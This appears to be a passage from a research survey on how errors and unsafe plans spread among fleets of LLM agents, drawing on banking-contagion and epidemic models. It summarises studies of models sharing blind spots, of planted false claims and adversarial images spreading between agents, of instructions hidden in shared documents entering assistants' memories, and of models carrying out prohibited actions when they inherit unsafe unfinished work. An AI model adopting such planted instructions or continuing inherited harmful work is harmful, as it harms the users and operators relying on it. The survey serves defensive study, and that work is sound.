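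*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. Hugging Face's leaderboard had 349 models and about 12,000 questions, and Stanford's HELM had 71 models and about 14,000 questions. Two accurate models agree most of the time because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often they chose the same wrong answer.

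On HELM, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected from choosing at random among three wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more. More accurate models also agreed more, even when they had different makers and designs. One pair on HELM, from Google and the company Writer, agreed on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between the two. A map of dependencies based on public links would have missed the connection that the models' answers revealed.

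This kind of agreement matters wherever one AI system checks another. When Kim and colleagues used one model to grade other models' answers, it overstated the accuracy of weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. The effect was often stronger for models from the same company as the grader. An invoice-checking agent that reviews the work of a similar agent is likewise likely to accept mistakes that it would make itself.

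They also had 20 models rate how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and used the ratings to simulate a labour market. If 20 firms each invited a random quarter of applicants to interview, only about 0.3% of applicants would get no invitation. When each firm used a randomly chosen model instead, about 20% got none. Part of this gap is surely legitimate, since even firms with excellent, entirely independent judgement would turn down the same unsuitable people. How much depends on what one thinks independent judgement would look like, and this difficulty affects nearly all of this evidence.

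Besides agreement on the wrong answer, an assessor needs to measure how often models fail on the same questions. Two models might rarely fail on the same question but choose the same wrong answer whenever they do. The overlap in failures determines how many agents are wrong at once, and agreement on the wrong answer determines whether a vote or a second opinion would catch the error.

Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how much language models' errors overlap. They gave small models from four families, Llama, Qwen, Mistral and GLM, questions with one right and one wrong answer, and recorded which ones each run got wrong. The average error correlation was 0.68 between two runs of the same model and 0.40 between runs of models from different families. At those correlations, the effective number of independent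 agents in a group of ten is about 1.4 with one model and 2.2 with a mixture. The runs were separate, so the correlation came from what the agents had in common and not from copying each other.

Begin and colleagues then let copies of a Llama model bet against each other in a simulated prediction market, where the price of a bet serves as the group's forecast. With 5 to 40 traders, accuracy stayed between 66% and 70%, no better than the 70% that one agent achieved alone. The effective number stayed between 1.4 and 1.5, much as the formula predicts.

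They traced a good part of the correlation to preference optimisation, a training stage in which developers push a model towards answers that people or other models prefer. Tülu 3, an open model family, includes versions saved before and after this stage. In the larger, 70-billion-parameter model, the stage raised accuracy from 68% to 78% and the error correlation from 0.47 to 0.75. Copies of the model became more alike as they improved, much as Haldane and May described in diversifying banks. Giving ten agents different roles, such as sceptic or subject expert, lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.44 with no clear loss of accuracy.

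These numbers probably don't apply directly to working agents. Most of the models had fewer than ten billion parameters, and the questions came from TruthfulQA, which tests popular misconceptions. Models trained on the same human writing are especially likely to get the same questions wrong on such a test. The 0.68 figure is also a correlation between errors, whereas ρ is a latent correlation. If each agent is wrong on 30% of questions, an error correlation of 0.68 corresponds to a ρ of about 0.88, but that value may not apply to rare failures at work.

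Larger models from different companies also make similar errors when they forecast real events. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the 27% of questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. By the formula above, three forecasters with a correlation of 0.77 count as about 1.2 independent forecasters. Spiro's figure of 1.3 is the limit the formula approaches as more such models are added.

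The correlation of 0.77 doesn't justify Spiro's description of the three models as a single oracle with noise. Spiro defines a forecast's error as the predicted probability minus the outcome, which is 1 or 0. By this definition, two people who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors, because their errors would depend only on what happened. Some of the correlation therefore reflects events that surprised everybody. Spiro compares it with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the comparison doesn't hold the questions constant.

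If people adopt the models' errors, the problem spreads beyond the AI systems. Spiro looked for signs of this in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022. The human forecasts moved towards what the models would later predict, with a correlation of 0.20. But they were also moving towards the truth, and once Spiro allowed for that, the remaining movement towards the models was small and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

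That is weak evidence of safety. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and Spiro estimates that an adequate test would need about 500 questions. The second forecast in each comparison was the first one recorded after 1 February 2023, when few people had been using ChatGPT for long. Metaculus users are also unusually good forecasters, with far smaller errors than any of the three models, so they had little reason to defer to the models. Spiro also compared errors by subject and found that people's mistakes before ChatGPT already resembled the models' mistakes. With only five subjects, this is little more than a hint, but it fits the simple explanation that the models learned from what people had written.

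### How much agreement should one expect?

Models' errors can coincide because some questions are hard for all of them. For example, a test might have 20 hard questions, each of which any model has a 90% chance of getting wrong, and 80 easy ones, where the chance is 2.5%. Two models whose errors are otherwise independent would each get 20% of the questions wrong on average. Both would be wrong on about 16% of the questions, compared with 4% if their errors were spread evenly over the test, and their error correlation would be 0.77.

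Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this thought to the two leaderboards that Kim and colleagues had used. (Nikhil Garg is an author of both papers.) They borrowed a method from educational testing, item response theory, in which the chance that model j answers question i correctly is

Φ(aᵢ × θⱼ + dᵢ)

where θⱼ is the model's ability, dᵢ is high for easy questions and low for hard ones, and aᵢ measures how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. They fitted this to the data and looked at the correlation it left unexplained. With difficulty in the baseline, most of the excess agreement shrank substantially, and for some pairs it turned slightly negative.

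A second experiment, however, suggests that the problem remains. When Jo and colleagues fitted the method to OpenAI's models alone, those models appeared almost independent of one another. The correlation among them reappeared as the researchers added models from other companies. If every model in a sample has the same blind spot, the method treats the resulting failures as a sign that the questions are hard. The blind spot becomes visible only when other models answer those questions correctly, so shared failure is hardest to detect when all the models in a population share it.

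Jo and colleagues prove that a baseline with enough hidden traits can reproduce any pattern of joint errors while treating the models as independent. More data of the same kind therefore wouldn't settle the question, and researchers have to decide on grounds other than fit what counts as an innocent explanation. For HELM, Jo and colleagues conclude that the question remains open. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, they found two clusters of models that seemed to reflect who built the models more than which subjects the models were good at, and they take this as evidence of some real monoculture.

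The objection matters less to someone who runs a fleet of agents than to someone who studies models. If every agent fails on the same unusual invoice format, suppliers go unpaid whether the format is hard or the agents are alike, so the operator should plan around the raw rate of joint failure. The baseline still matters when choosing a remedy, because a second model can help if the first has a blind spot of its own, but not if every model fails at the task.

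An assessor should therefore start by counting the days, or the tasks drawn from the fleet's actual work, on which one agent failed, two failed, or half of them failed. Any correlation should be reported with the individual failure rate and identified as a correlation between failures or between latent scores. The assessor can then report how far joint failure exceeds two baselines, one that allows only for each model's accuracy and one that also allows for the difficulty of the tasks. If joint failure exceeds both baselines, the finding is fairly solid. If the two comparisons disagree, the report should give both results and state which models and tasks were in the sample. The sample should include some models that the fleet doesn't use.

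### A floor that more agents cannot lower

Measurements like these can show that a fleet of agents shares a weakness. Nagaraj and Lee work out when running more agents fails to dilute it. In their model, an agent's loss in a given period has two parts. One is its share of a shock that hits all agents on the same base model, with probability p and size M. The other comes from the agent's own mishaps, which are independent of other agents' mishaps and cause an average loss of μ. They measure risk by expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases, such as the worst 5%.

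As the fleet grows, the agents' own mishaps average out and the shock remains. If s is the share of cases that count as the worst, and p is no larger than s, the expected shortfall per agent approaches

M × p/s + μ

In the example, M is 1, p is 3%, μ is 0.15 and s is 5%. The expected loss is 0.03 + 0.15 = 0.18. All periods with a shock fall within the worst 5% and make up three-fifths of it, so the average loss there is 0.6 + 0.15 = 0.75. That average would fall towards 0.15 as agents were added if there were no shock, but with the shock even the ten-thousandth agent doesn't lower it. Because 0.75 is a loss per agent, the total loss in bad periods grows in proportion to the number of agents.

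Pooling reduces the safety margin each agent needs until the margin reaches the floor. In another of Nagaraj and Lee's simulations, which used invented dollar figures, a single customer-service agent needed a margin of $2,245. The margin per agent fell to $153 with 256 independent agents, but only to $782 with 256 agents on a shared model. A company that tested only small fleets might see the early improvement and wrongly expect it to continue.

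The result partly follows from the assumptions, since adding agents can't dilute a shock that hits the new ones too. The formula is more useful for showing what would lower the floor: a smaller or rarer shock, or a smaller share of agents exposed to it. Suppose half the fleet moves to a second model, whose shocks are just as likely as the first model's but independent of them. The expected shortfall in the worst 5% of periods falls only from 0.75 to 0.66, because shocks half the size now come almost twice as often. In the worst 1%, it falls from 1.15 to 0.70. The benefit is concentrated in the most extreme periods, which matters when deciding whether to add a second model. It would shrink if the two models' shocks tended to coincide, as the correlations between different companies' models suggest they might.

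The floor could be too low if either of two other assumptions is wrong. The first is that the agents' own mishaps are independent, which they won't be if agents copy each other under stress. The second is that the probability of a shock stays the same as the fleet grows. That may be reasonable for an outage, but an attacker has more to gain from breaking a model that ten thousand agents use than one that ten use.

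## Modelling how losses and errors pass through a network

A count of joint failures doesn't show why the agents failed together. They may all run on the same faulty model, or one of them may have made a mistake and passed it to the rest. The difference matters because a second model helps against a shared fault, while a mistake that passes between agents calls for a check between them. For more than two decades, economists have modelled how losses pass between banks. Their models need only what each bank owes and to whom, what it owns, and how much it can lose before it fails.

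### Clearing a chain of debts

Eisenberg and Noe (2001), in *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems*, work out what every bank in a network ends up paying when some can't pay in full. A bank never pays more than it owes or more than it has. Its owners keep nothing until it has paid its creditors, and if the money runs short, each creditor gets a share in proportion to what the bank owes it. Bank i therefore pays

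pᵢ = min(oᵢ, cᵢ + Σⱼ aⱼᵢ × pⱼ)

where oᵢ is everything it owes, cᵢ is what it owns outside the network, and aⱼᵢ is the share of bank j's debts that j owes to i.

Suppose A owes B 100 but has only 50, while B owes C 90 and has 20 of its own. A pays 50, so B now has 70 and pays all of it to C. If A had paid in full, B would have had 120, paid C 90 and kept 30 for its owners. That 30 is B's buffer, and B defaults only because A's shortfall of 50 is larger. B's owners lose the 30, and C receives 20 less than it is owed. Together these losses equal the 50 that A failed to pay.

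Debts often run in loops, so what a bank can pay depends on what its own debtors receive from it. Suppose D has 30 of its own and owes 60 to E and 40 to depositors, while E has 50 of its own and owes 50 to D and 50 to depositors. If E pays in full, D has 80, which it splits in proportion to its debts, so E gets 48 of the 60 it is owed. That leaves E with 98, 2 short of the 100 it owes, so D gets 49 instead of 50 and has to cut its own payments again. Total payments settle at about 78.6 for D and 97.1 for E. Eisenberg and Noe proved that a consistent set of payments always exists and, under mild conditions, that there is only one. The usual way to find it, as in this example, is to assume that everyone pays in full, then lower the payments round by round until they stop changing.

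The rounds shrink quickly in this example because only 30% of any further loss to D comes back to it through E. The rest falls on depositors, who pass nothing on.

### Cascades, early distress and forced sales

Gai and Kapadia (2008), in *Contagion in Financial Networks*, studied how likely a single failure is to spread through a large network and how far it would go. A lender fails if its loss from one borrower's default exceeds its capital buffer. For example, a bank might have lent 20% of its assets to other banks in equal amounts, hold a buffer of 4% of its assets and recover nothing from a borrower that defaults. If it has four borrowers, one default costs it 5% of its assets and it fails, but if it has six, one default costs it 3.3% and it survives. A cascade can run through much of the network if each failing bank causes more than one other to fail on average.

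More links between banks make each bank harder to bring down but give a failure more ways to spread. Gai and Kapadia found that contagion can be very unlikely yet extremely widespread when it occurs. They add that whether a system survived large shocks in the past is a poor guide to whether it will survive future ones.

In the clearing model, a bank passes on no loss until it defaults. DebtRank, which Battiston and colleagues introduced in 2012, passes on distress earlier. If a bank with capital of 20 has lent 10 to a borrower, and the borrower loses half its capital, DebtRank counts half the loan as lost. The lender loses 5, a quarter of its capital, although the borrower is still paying. Each bank passes on its distress only once, so loops of lending can't inflate the total.

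The insurer AIG shows why early distress matters. AIG had sold banks guarantees against losses on pools of mortgages and other assets. Glasserman and Young (2016) recount in their survey *Contagion in Financial Networks* that many of those pools never lost enough for AIG to owe a payout. But the guarantees became more valuable as the pools deteriorated, so the banks demanded collateral, and those demands brought AIG down.

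Losses can also pass between firms that owe each other nothing. Suppose a bank has assets of 100 and debts of 92, and must keep capital of at least 8% of its assets. A 1% fall in the value of its assets leaves it with assets of 99 and capital of 7, which is enough for only 87.5 of assets. It has to sell 11.5 of assets to repay debt, even though it lost only 1. If many banks hold the same asset, the sale lowers the price for all of them and forces further sales. Glasserman and Young describe a case from August 2007, when some hedge funds had to raise cash quickly and sold American shares. Other funds that used similar computerised strategies, but had no contracts with the sellers, suffered large losses within days.

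Whether it helps for firms to hold different assets depends partly on how much they have borrowed. In a model by Chen, Iyengar and Moallemi that Glasserman and Young summarise, firms with little debt amplify shocks least when they all hold the same mix of assets, while firms with heavy debt amplify them least when they split into two groups that share no assets.

### Dense links against small and large shocks

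Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) compared network shapes while varying the size of the first loss. As an illustration, suppose ten identical banks each have a buffer of 5 and large debts to other banks, and one bank loses 38. Its buffer absorbs 5, so 33 passes to its creditors. If every bank has borrowed equally from every other, each of the nine creditors loses about 3.7 and survives. If the banks instead form a ring in which each has borrowed from only one other, the next bank takes the whole 33, absorbs 5 and passes on 28. Seven banks fail before the eighth absorbs the last of the loss.

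If the first bank loses 60 instead, each creditor in the dense network loses about 6.1, which is more than its buffer, so all ten banks fail. This happens whenever the first bank's loss exceeds 50, the combined buffers of all ten banks. Two separate groups of five would do better against this shock, because one group would fail and the other would lose nothing.

An existing rule limits this danger by capping the size of each link between banks, though not the number of links. Glasserman and Young point out that the first bank can bring down the dense network only if it owes each of the others more than that creditor's entire buffer. The Basel Committee limits a bank's exposure to any one borrower to 25% of its core capital, and has proposed a 15% limit between the largest banks.

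### How much do defaults explain?

Glasserman and Young (2015) argue in *How likely is contagion in financial networks?* that contagion is less likely than the picture of falling dominoes suggests. In their survey, they illustrate this with a mortgage company that has assets of 100 and a buffer of 5. All its debt is owed to a bank whose buffer is also 5. The company fails if it loses more than 5, but the bank fails only if the company loses more than 10. If the company has a 1% chance of losing more than 5, its chance of losing more than 10 is below 1 in 10,000 for the family of loss distributions they use. Two unrelated failures, each with a 1% chance, would coincide about as often.

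They also derive a ceiling for a whole system. If banks are alike in size and risk, links between them raise expected losses by at most

δ / (1 − β)

where δ is each bank's chance of failing from its own losses and β is the largest share of its debts that any bank owes to other financial firms. Among 90 large European banks, they estimated that this share ranged from about 2% to 43%, with a median of 12%. With δ at 1% and β at 43%, the links add at most about 1.8%. Most of what banks owe is owed to depositors and other outsiders, so losses leave the network quickly. The effect could be larger if bank sizes differ greatly.

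The ceiling assumes that the larger the loss from a shock already is, the more likely it is to grow no further. It also leaves out the costs of bankruptcy. Lehman's creditors recovered about 28% of what the bank owed them, and the disorderly collapse itself destroyed some of the missing value. In Glasserman and Young's extended model, with β at 43%, the ceiling disappears once a default destroys more than about 1.3 units of extra value for each unit of shortfall, and losses can then grow as they circulate.

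The usual reply is that forced sales and panic do more damage than unpaid debts, and Glasserman and Young largely agree. In their account, the days after Lehman's bankruptcy looked more like a run than a cascade of defaults. The most important direct casualty was a money-market fund that held Lehman's debt. Investors then withdrew money from other such funds, including some that held none, and lenders hoarded cash because they couldn't tell who was sound. Glasserman and Young consider loss of confidence one of the most important ways a financial network amplifies risk. A model that includes only contractual links can therefore badly underestimate a crisis, even if it represents those links accurately.

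### From debts to instructions

When one agent relies on work from another, the sender owes it correct work, as a borrower owes a lender money. The sender defaults when it hands over wrong work as if it were right. The buffer is whatever lets the recipient notice and correct the error before acting, such as access to the original request, a test that would fail, or time to redo the work. In the earlier data migration example, the agent that wrote the code had no buffer against a wrong cut-off date because it knew the date only from the plan.

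A bank with capital of 30 can absorb any loss up to 30, whatever the cause, but an agent's buffer stops only some kinds of error. For example, a software test that catches every crash may miss every wrong date. A single number for an agent's resilience can therefore mislead in a way that a bank's capital figure doesn't.

If a bank is 60 short and has three equal creditors, each creditor loses 20. Some failures between agents divide the same way. If an agent finishes only 50 of 100 invoices, the agents waiting for them share the shortfall of 50, and the clearing model applies almost unchanged. But a wrong instruction, such as an incorrect date sent to three agents, passes to each of them in full.

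The mathematics of the clearing model depends on this division. The shares aᵢⱼ of a bank's debts add up to at most 1, so other banks can't receive more loss in total than the first bank passes on. This keeps total losses finite even when debts form loops. No similar limit applies to the total error that an agent's recipients can receive.

Suppose each agent passes its work to three others, and checks at each handover stop half of the errors. One wrong instruction then leads to an average of 1.5 errors in the first layer below it, 2.25 in the second, about 3.4 in the third and about five in the fourth. Epidemiologists measure the same kind of growth with the reproduction number, which here is 1.5. To stop the growth, checks would have to catch more than two-thirds of errors. If an organisation adds recipients without improving its checks, errors can start to multiply even if no agent gets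 any worse.

Forced sales and panic plausibly have counterparts in AI systems too. Three model providers might each handle 80 requests a second and have capacity for 100. If one fails and its customers split evenly between the other two, each will receive 120 requests a second and may also fail, even though no provider depends on another. A company that finds one wrong instruction may have to halt even agents that never received it, because nobody knows which results relied on it. A good record of what each agent used would shorten that halt, much as better information about Lehman's debts might have calmed some of its counterparties.

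### Do errors grow or shrink between agents?

Recent experiments disagree, largely because they gave the agents different tasks. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents on questions from ten fields, using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. They split each answer into single factual claims and scored how poorly reference facts supported them, from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell by about a third, from 0.422 at the first agent to 0.272 at the last, meaning that the last agent's claims were better supported.

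Each agent in these chains saw the original question as well as all the earlier answers, so it could start again if an earlier answer looked doubtful. The repeated rewriting that Hammond and colleagues tested steadily lost information. Even in the more favourable set-up, accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769, possibly because later agents removed some correct statements along with doubtful ones.

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted one false claim in a team of agents and tracked how many came to repeat or rely on it. By the end, the share was 100% in teams arranged around a central hub, 98% where all agents talked to one another, 92% in layered chains, and 82% in layers whose members also talked among themselves.

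They fitted a simple model to these runs, with one probability that a link passes the claim on in a given round and another that an agent drops it. In the fully connected teams, a single link had only a 37% chance of passing the claim on, compared with 92% in the chains. The claim still spread almost everywhere, because each agent heard it from many others. The chance that an agent dropped the claim was at most 2.5% per round. A planted claim is a harsh test, since it may be more specific and more confidently worded than agents' own errors. But the near absence of correction is worrying, because teams of agents are supposed to catch one another's mistakes.

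The way researchers count errors can change how much spread they measure. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) re-scores an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and the booking agent had instructions to use the wrong airport. The automatic judge compared the agents' statements with the correct facts. When an agent reported that a teammate had named the wrong airport, the judge counted the report as a new error. The more agents report errors, the more spread such a judge measures, even though the reports are attempts to stop it. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by leaving out mentions that an agent explicitly rejected or denied.

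### Comparing ways to organise agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the largest comparison of team designs, with 260 combinations of model, design and task. The nine models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The six sets of tasks covered web research, financial analysis, office work, planning in Minecraft, software repair and command-line work. Single agents and teams had the same tools, instructions and overall computing budget.

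| Design | Tasks failed | Extra turns compared with one agent | Trace-level error amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 53% | – | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, answers simply joined together | 63% | 58% | 17.2 |
| Agents that debate with each other | 52% | 263% | 7.8 |
| Central coordinator | 54% | 285% | 4.4 |
| Coordinator plus direct contact between agents | 55% | 515% | 5.1 |

Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated the figure of 17.2 from the text the agents produced while working. It measures the extra work that coordination failures caused, and doesn't mean that independent agents made 17 times as many mistakes. The researchers estimated that teams failed about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as a single agent. The average failure rates in the table imply a ratio of 1.18 for independent agents and roughly 1 for the other designs.

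The trace-level figure also didn't help predict success once the researchers controlled for other features of the teams. That is weak evidence that amplification is harmless, because they used a single value for each design across all tasks, which left too little variation to show an effect reliably. The independent agents never exchanged messages. Their errors reached the final answer because nobody compared their answers, so the result for these agents reflects missing checks more than errors spreading from agent to agent.

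Designs in which agents checked each other's work reduced factual errors by 23% on average and by 31% in financial analysis, where figures are easier to verify. The coordinator was best at catching omissions: agents left out something they needed in 16–25% of cases when working alone, but in 8% with a coordinator. Numerical errors fell less, from 21–24% to 18%. Adding direct contact between agents to a coordinator raised numerical errors to 26% and misunderstandings between agents from 2% to 12% of cases.

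Success depended more on the task than on the design. In financial analysis, where agents can study separate parts of a company in parallel, a coordinator raised the success rate from 35% to 63%. In the Minecraft planning tasks, where each step depends on the one before, a coordinator cut the rate from 57% to 28%, and independent agents succeeded in only 17% of cases. Splitting such a task adds handovers that a single agent doesn't need, so delegating less may sometimes be the simplest way to prevent a delegation cascade.

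### Predicting the path of an error

Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Errors to System Failures*, come closest to building a clearing model for agents. They ran each question twice, once normally and once with an error inserted, and used a separate model to score how much each agent's input and output changed. From these pairs they estimated how strongly each agent responds to a change in its input. If a coding agent passes on 0.8 of a change in the plan and a reviewer passes on 0.5 of a change in the code, that path has a strength of 0.4. The predicted effect on the final answer is the sum over all paths. Glasserman and Young add up the knock-on losses between banks in the same way, except that the shares of a loss each bank passes on can't add up to more than 1.

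Yu and colleagues tested six ways of organising agents, including chains, votes, debates and hierarchies, with three Qwen models of 9 to 122 billion parameters. They predicted how far errors would spread in each condition. Their ranking of the conditions had an average correlation of 0.84 with the measured ranking, compared with 0.47 for a regression that left out the individual agents. An organisation could therefore learn a good deal about the whole system by measuring its agents separately. However, the scores measure how much an answer changes, not the probability that a task fails. The method also assumes that agents keep responding the same way after they are measured.

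A second method gives smaller gains. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a model that learns separately how correct and incorrect senders affect the agent that receives their work. The paper measures how often the method gives a wrong answer a higher risk score than a right one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Across three team designs, it improved on an established method by about 0.05. Following risk over several steps added another 0.03 in chains of agents. An answer's history does add information beyond the answer itself, but apparently not much.

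### When another checker helps

An extra checking agent can stop an error only if it notices something the first agent missed. Similar models share blind spots, and Reid and colleagues warn that agents also tend to conform to each other's conclusions instead of judging independently. An agent may also check less carefully when it knows that others are checking.

The error correlations that Begin and colleagues measured allow a rough estimate of how many errors a checker misses when it shares the first agent's blind spots. Suppose every agent is wrong on 30% of yes-or-no questions, and the checker answers each question again and objects if it disagrees. If both run on the same model, both are wrong on about 23% of questions, so the checker misses 78% of the first agent's errors.

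| Checker | Errors it misses | Right answers it objects to | Errors passed on if each agent has three recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model (correlation 0.68) | 78% | 10% | 2.3 |
| Model from another family (0.40) | 58% | 18% | 1.7 |
| Fully independent (0) | 30% | 30% | 0.9 |

Only the fully independent checker stops the growth, but it flags three times as many right answers as a copy of the first model would, and somebody has to settle those disputes. The percentages are only illustrative, because the correlations may not hold for working agents. Checking an answer can also be easier than producing one, as with arithmetic or code that can be tested by running it.

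The table still overstates how well a same-model checker works, because it assumes that the check at each handover is an independent chance to catch the error. In the earlier example, each agent has three recipients and each check stops half of all errors. If every check runs on the same model, the errors that pass the first check may be the ones that model can't detect. They would then pass every later check too and reach all 81 agents in the fourth layer. An initial error would produce an average of about 40 wrong outputs in that layer instead of five, even though each check, tested separately, still stops half of all errors.

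Using a different model for the checker helps only if that model is good enough. Kim, Gu and colleagues tested 13 mixed teams on web research. Under a central coordinator, mixed teams scored on average 12.6 percentage points lower than teams using only the stronger model. Where agents debated as equals, mixing raised scores by 2 points, mostly because of the stronger member. The study tested whole teams rather than checkers, but its results suggest that the harm from a weaker model's mistakes can outweigh the benefit of using a different model.

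Giving the checker its own evidence may work better. Yu and colleagues used their model to choose an agent, then gave it documents retrieved using the original question. Accuracy was on average 19 percentage points higher than in teams without retrieval, and the teams processed 16% more text. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of the documents from the effect of choosing which agent received them. But the documents came from outside the chain, so an earlier agent's mistake couldn't have corrupted them. In the data migration, a reviewer running on the same model as the planner could have caught the wrong cut-off date by reading the customer's original request. Even the best available model would have approved the code if it had only the plan to compare it with.

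## Modelling spread between agents with epidemic equations

In the earlier example where checks stop half of all errors, the number of errors still grows by half in every layer indefinitely. In a real population the growth slows, because errors increasingly reach agents that already have them and some agents correct themselves. Epidemic models include both effects. The simplest ones assume a well-mixed population, in which every agent is equally likely to interact with every other, so they need much less data than a clearing model but can't predict which agent will fail next.

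### Susceptible, infected, recovered

The standard model comes from public health physicians who worked between 1900 and 1935, according to Brauer (2017), in *Mathematical epidemiology*. It divides a population into a susceptible share S, an infected share I and a recovered share R. Each day, β × S × I of the population becomes infected and γ × I recovers. β is the number of contacts a day times the chance that a contact passes the infection on, and an infection lasts 1/γ days on average. The basic reproduction number is therefore

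R0 = contacts per day × chance of adoption × days infected = β/γ

Suppose an agent with a wrong exchange rate sends its work to three others a day, a quarter of them adopt the rate, and the agent keeps using it for two days. R0 is 3 × 0.25 × 2 = 1.5. If someone corrects each agent after one day, R0 falls to 0.75.

An infection dies out if R0 is below 1 and can grow into an epidemic if it is above 1. The physician Ronald Ross found the first such threshold when he showed that malaria could disappear if the number of mosquitoes fell below a critical level, even if some remained. An infection can still do harm when R0 is below 1, because one initial infection leads to an average of 1/(1 − R0) infections, counting itself. That is two infections at an R0 of 0.5 and ten at 0.9.

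Above the threshold, growth stops once the susceptible share has fallen to 1/R0, but the agents infected by then still pass the error on for a while. If a share p of a large population eventually catches it, each agent meets R0 × p infectious contacts on average and escapes them all with probability e^(−R0 × p). The final size of the outbreak therefore satisfies

p = 1 − e^(−R0 × p)

In the standard SIR model, the share of agents eventually infected is about 31% at an R0 of 1.2, 58% at 1.5, 80% at 2 and 94% at 3. Near the threshold of R0 = 1, a small change in how quickly agents correct themselves can greatly change that share.

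All this assumes that recovery brings immunity. If it doesn't, agents become susceptible again, and an infection with R0 above 1 can persist indefinitely. In the simplest model of this kind, the infected share settles at 1 − 1/R0, or half the population at an R0 of 2.

### What infection means for an agent

Wu and colleagues, whose audit found unintended links between test environments, apply these states to sessions. A session is one run of an agent with its own working context. An unsafe plan spreads between sessions through messages, files or records of earlier work. A session is susceptible while its context is clean, exposed once it has received the plan, and infected once it acts on the plan or passes it on. It recovers when it drops the plan or when an operator isolates or resets it. The model's weights never change, so the same model can be infected in one session and susceptible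 in another.

Resetting an agent clears its context but doesn't make it immune, because the new session runs on the same weights and is as susceptible as the old one. Infection in agents is therefore more like gonorrhoea, which people can catch again after treatment, than measles, which leaves people immune once they recover.

The model also separates the chance that an agent starts an unsafe plan from the chance that it adopts one from another agent. If an agent starts an unsafe plan in 1 of 100,000 decisions, a fleet that makes 100,000 independent decisions a day has a 63% chance of starting at least one that day. Whether the plan then spreads depends on how other agents respond to it, which ordinary tests don't measure.

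Wu and colleagues tested adoption in 20 scenarios, including network checks, refunds and medical messages. Each model received every scenario once as a legitimate task, once as a direct harmful request, and once as unfinished work already heading towards the same harmful action, where the only new instruction was to continue. A protected log recorded whether the model carried out the prohibited action.

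| Model | Normal task | Direct harmful request | Inherited unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0% | 90% | 95% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 5% | 40% | 85% |
| GLM-5.3 | 0% | 20% | 55% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0% | 10% | 40% |

All four models did harm in more scenarios when they inherited the plan than when someone asked them directly, although the difference for the Qwen model was a single scenario. If the last column measured how often agents adopt a plan and pass it on, R0 would exceed 1 once an infected GLM-5.3-Flash session handed its work to more than 2.5 others, or a Qwen session to just over one. But the benchmark didn't test whether recipients passed the plan on, and Wu and colleagues neither observed an outbreak nor estimated R0.

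With only 20 scenarios, a result of zero in the other columns is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%. An agent can also avoid harm without recovering. When the DeepSeek model inherited only part of the unsafe work, it did no harm in 60 runs but completed none of the tasks safely. It timed out in 22 runs and left the other 38 unresolved.

### Simulations with assumed contacts

*Agent Smith* (Gu, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) had applied epidemic equations to AI agents much earlier. It simulated image-reading agents that chatted in random pairs and kept recent pictures in an album. One altered image made an agent produce harmful text and share the image in later chats. In a simulation of a million agents, nearly all became infected within 27 to 31 rounds of chat.

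The equations closely matched the simulations, which isn't surprising because both assume random pairing. Agents recovered when newer pictures pushed the image out of the album. An agent could infect its partner only when it asked the question, which happened in half its chats, so R0 is the infection rate divided by twice the recovery rate. Gu and colleagues therefore found that the image dies out if the infection rate is at most twice the recovery rate. To save computing, they started the million-agent run with the image in 1,024 albums. By their formula, starting with one would have added at least 14 rounds. The threshold is the lasting result, since the AI models are long out of date.

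Calculating R0 from a measured adoption rate also requires a contact rate, which is often a guess. *AgentWorm* (2026) assumes that each agent has five contacts per cycle and multiplies this by measured attack success rates of 0.40 to 0.84, for an R0 of 2.0 to 4.2. These figures cover only one cycle. Infections last much longer if operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, and the paper's R0 for the whole infection is then 21 to 32. The paper projects that about 95% of agents would be infected at any time, even with the most resistant model.

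By the same formula, that share falls to 37% if operators clean half the infected agents in each cycle. With one contact per cycle instead of five, the infection dies out even among the least resistant agents. The forecast therefore depends at least as much on assumptions about contacts and cleaning as on the AI models.

### Measuring spread through shared documents

*Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) comes closer to measuring R0, because its simulated agents follow a work schedule instead of meeting at random. Each person has an assistant with a private memory. The assistants never communicate directly and only read and write documents that their users exchange. The experimenters planted a message in a document and tracked which assistants saved the message's goal to memory and reproduced it in later documents.

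In 36 small settings with 3 to 12 assistants, the goal reached an average of 38% of assistants running on GPT-5.6 Luna, 47% on Kimi-K2.6, 85% on GPT-OSS-120B and 98% on DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model then ran in three larger settings, for a total of 12 runs, each with 30 agents and three planted documents.

| Model | Agents reached | R, agents infected in steps 0–15 | R, agents infected in steps 16–30 |
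|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 60–80% | 1.32 | 0.94 |
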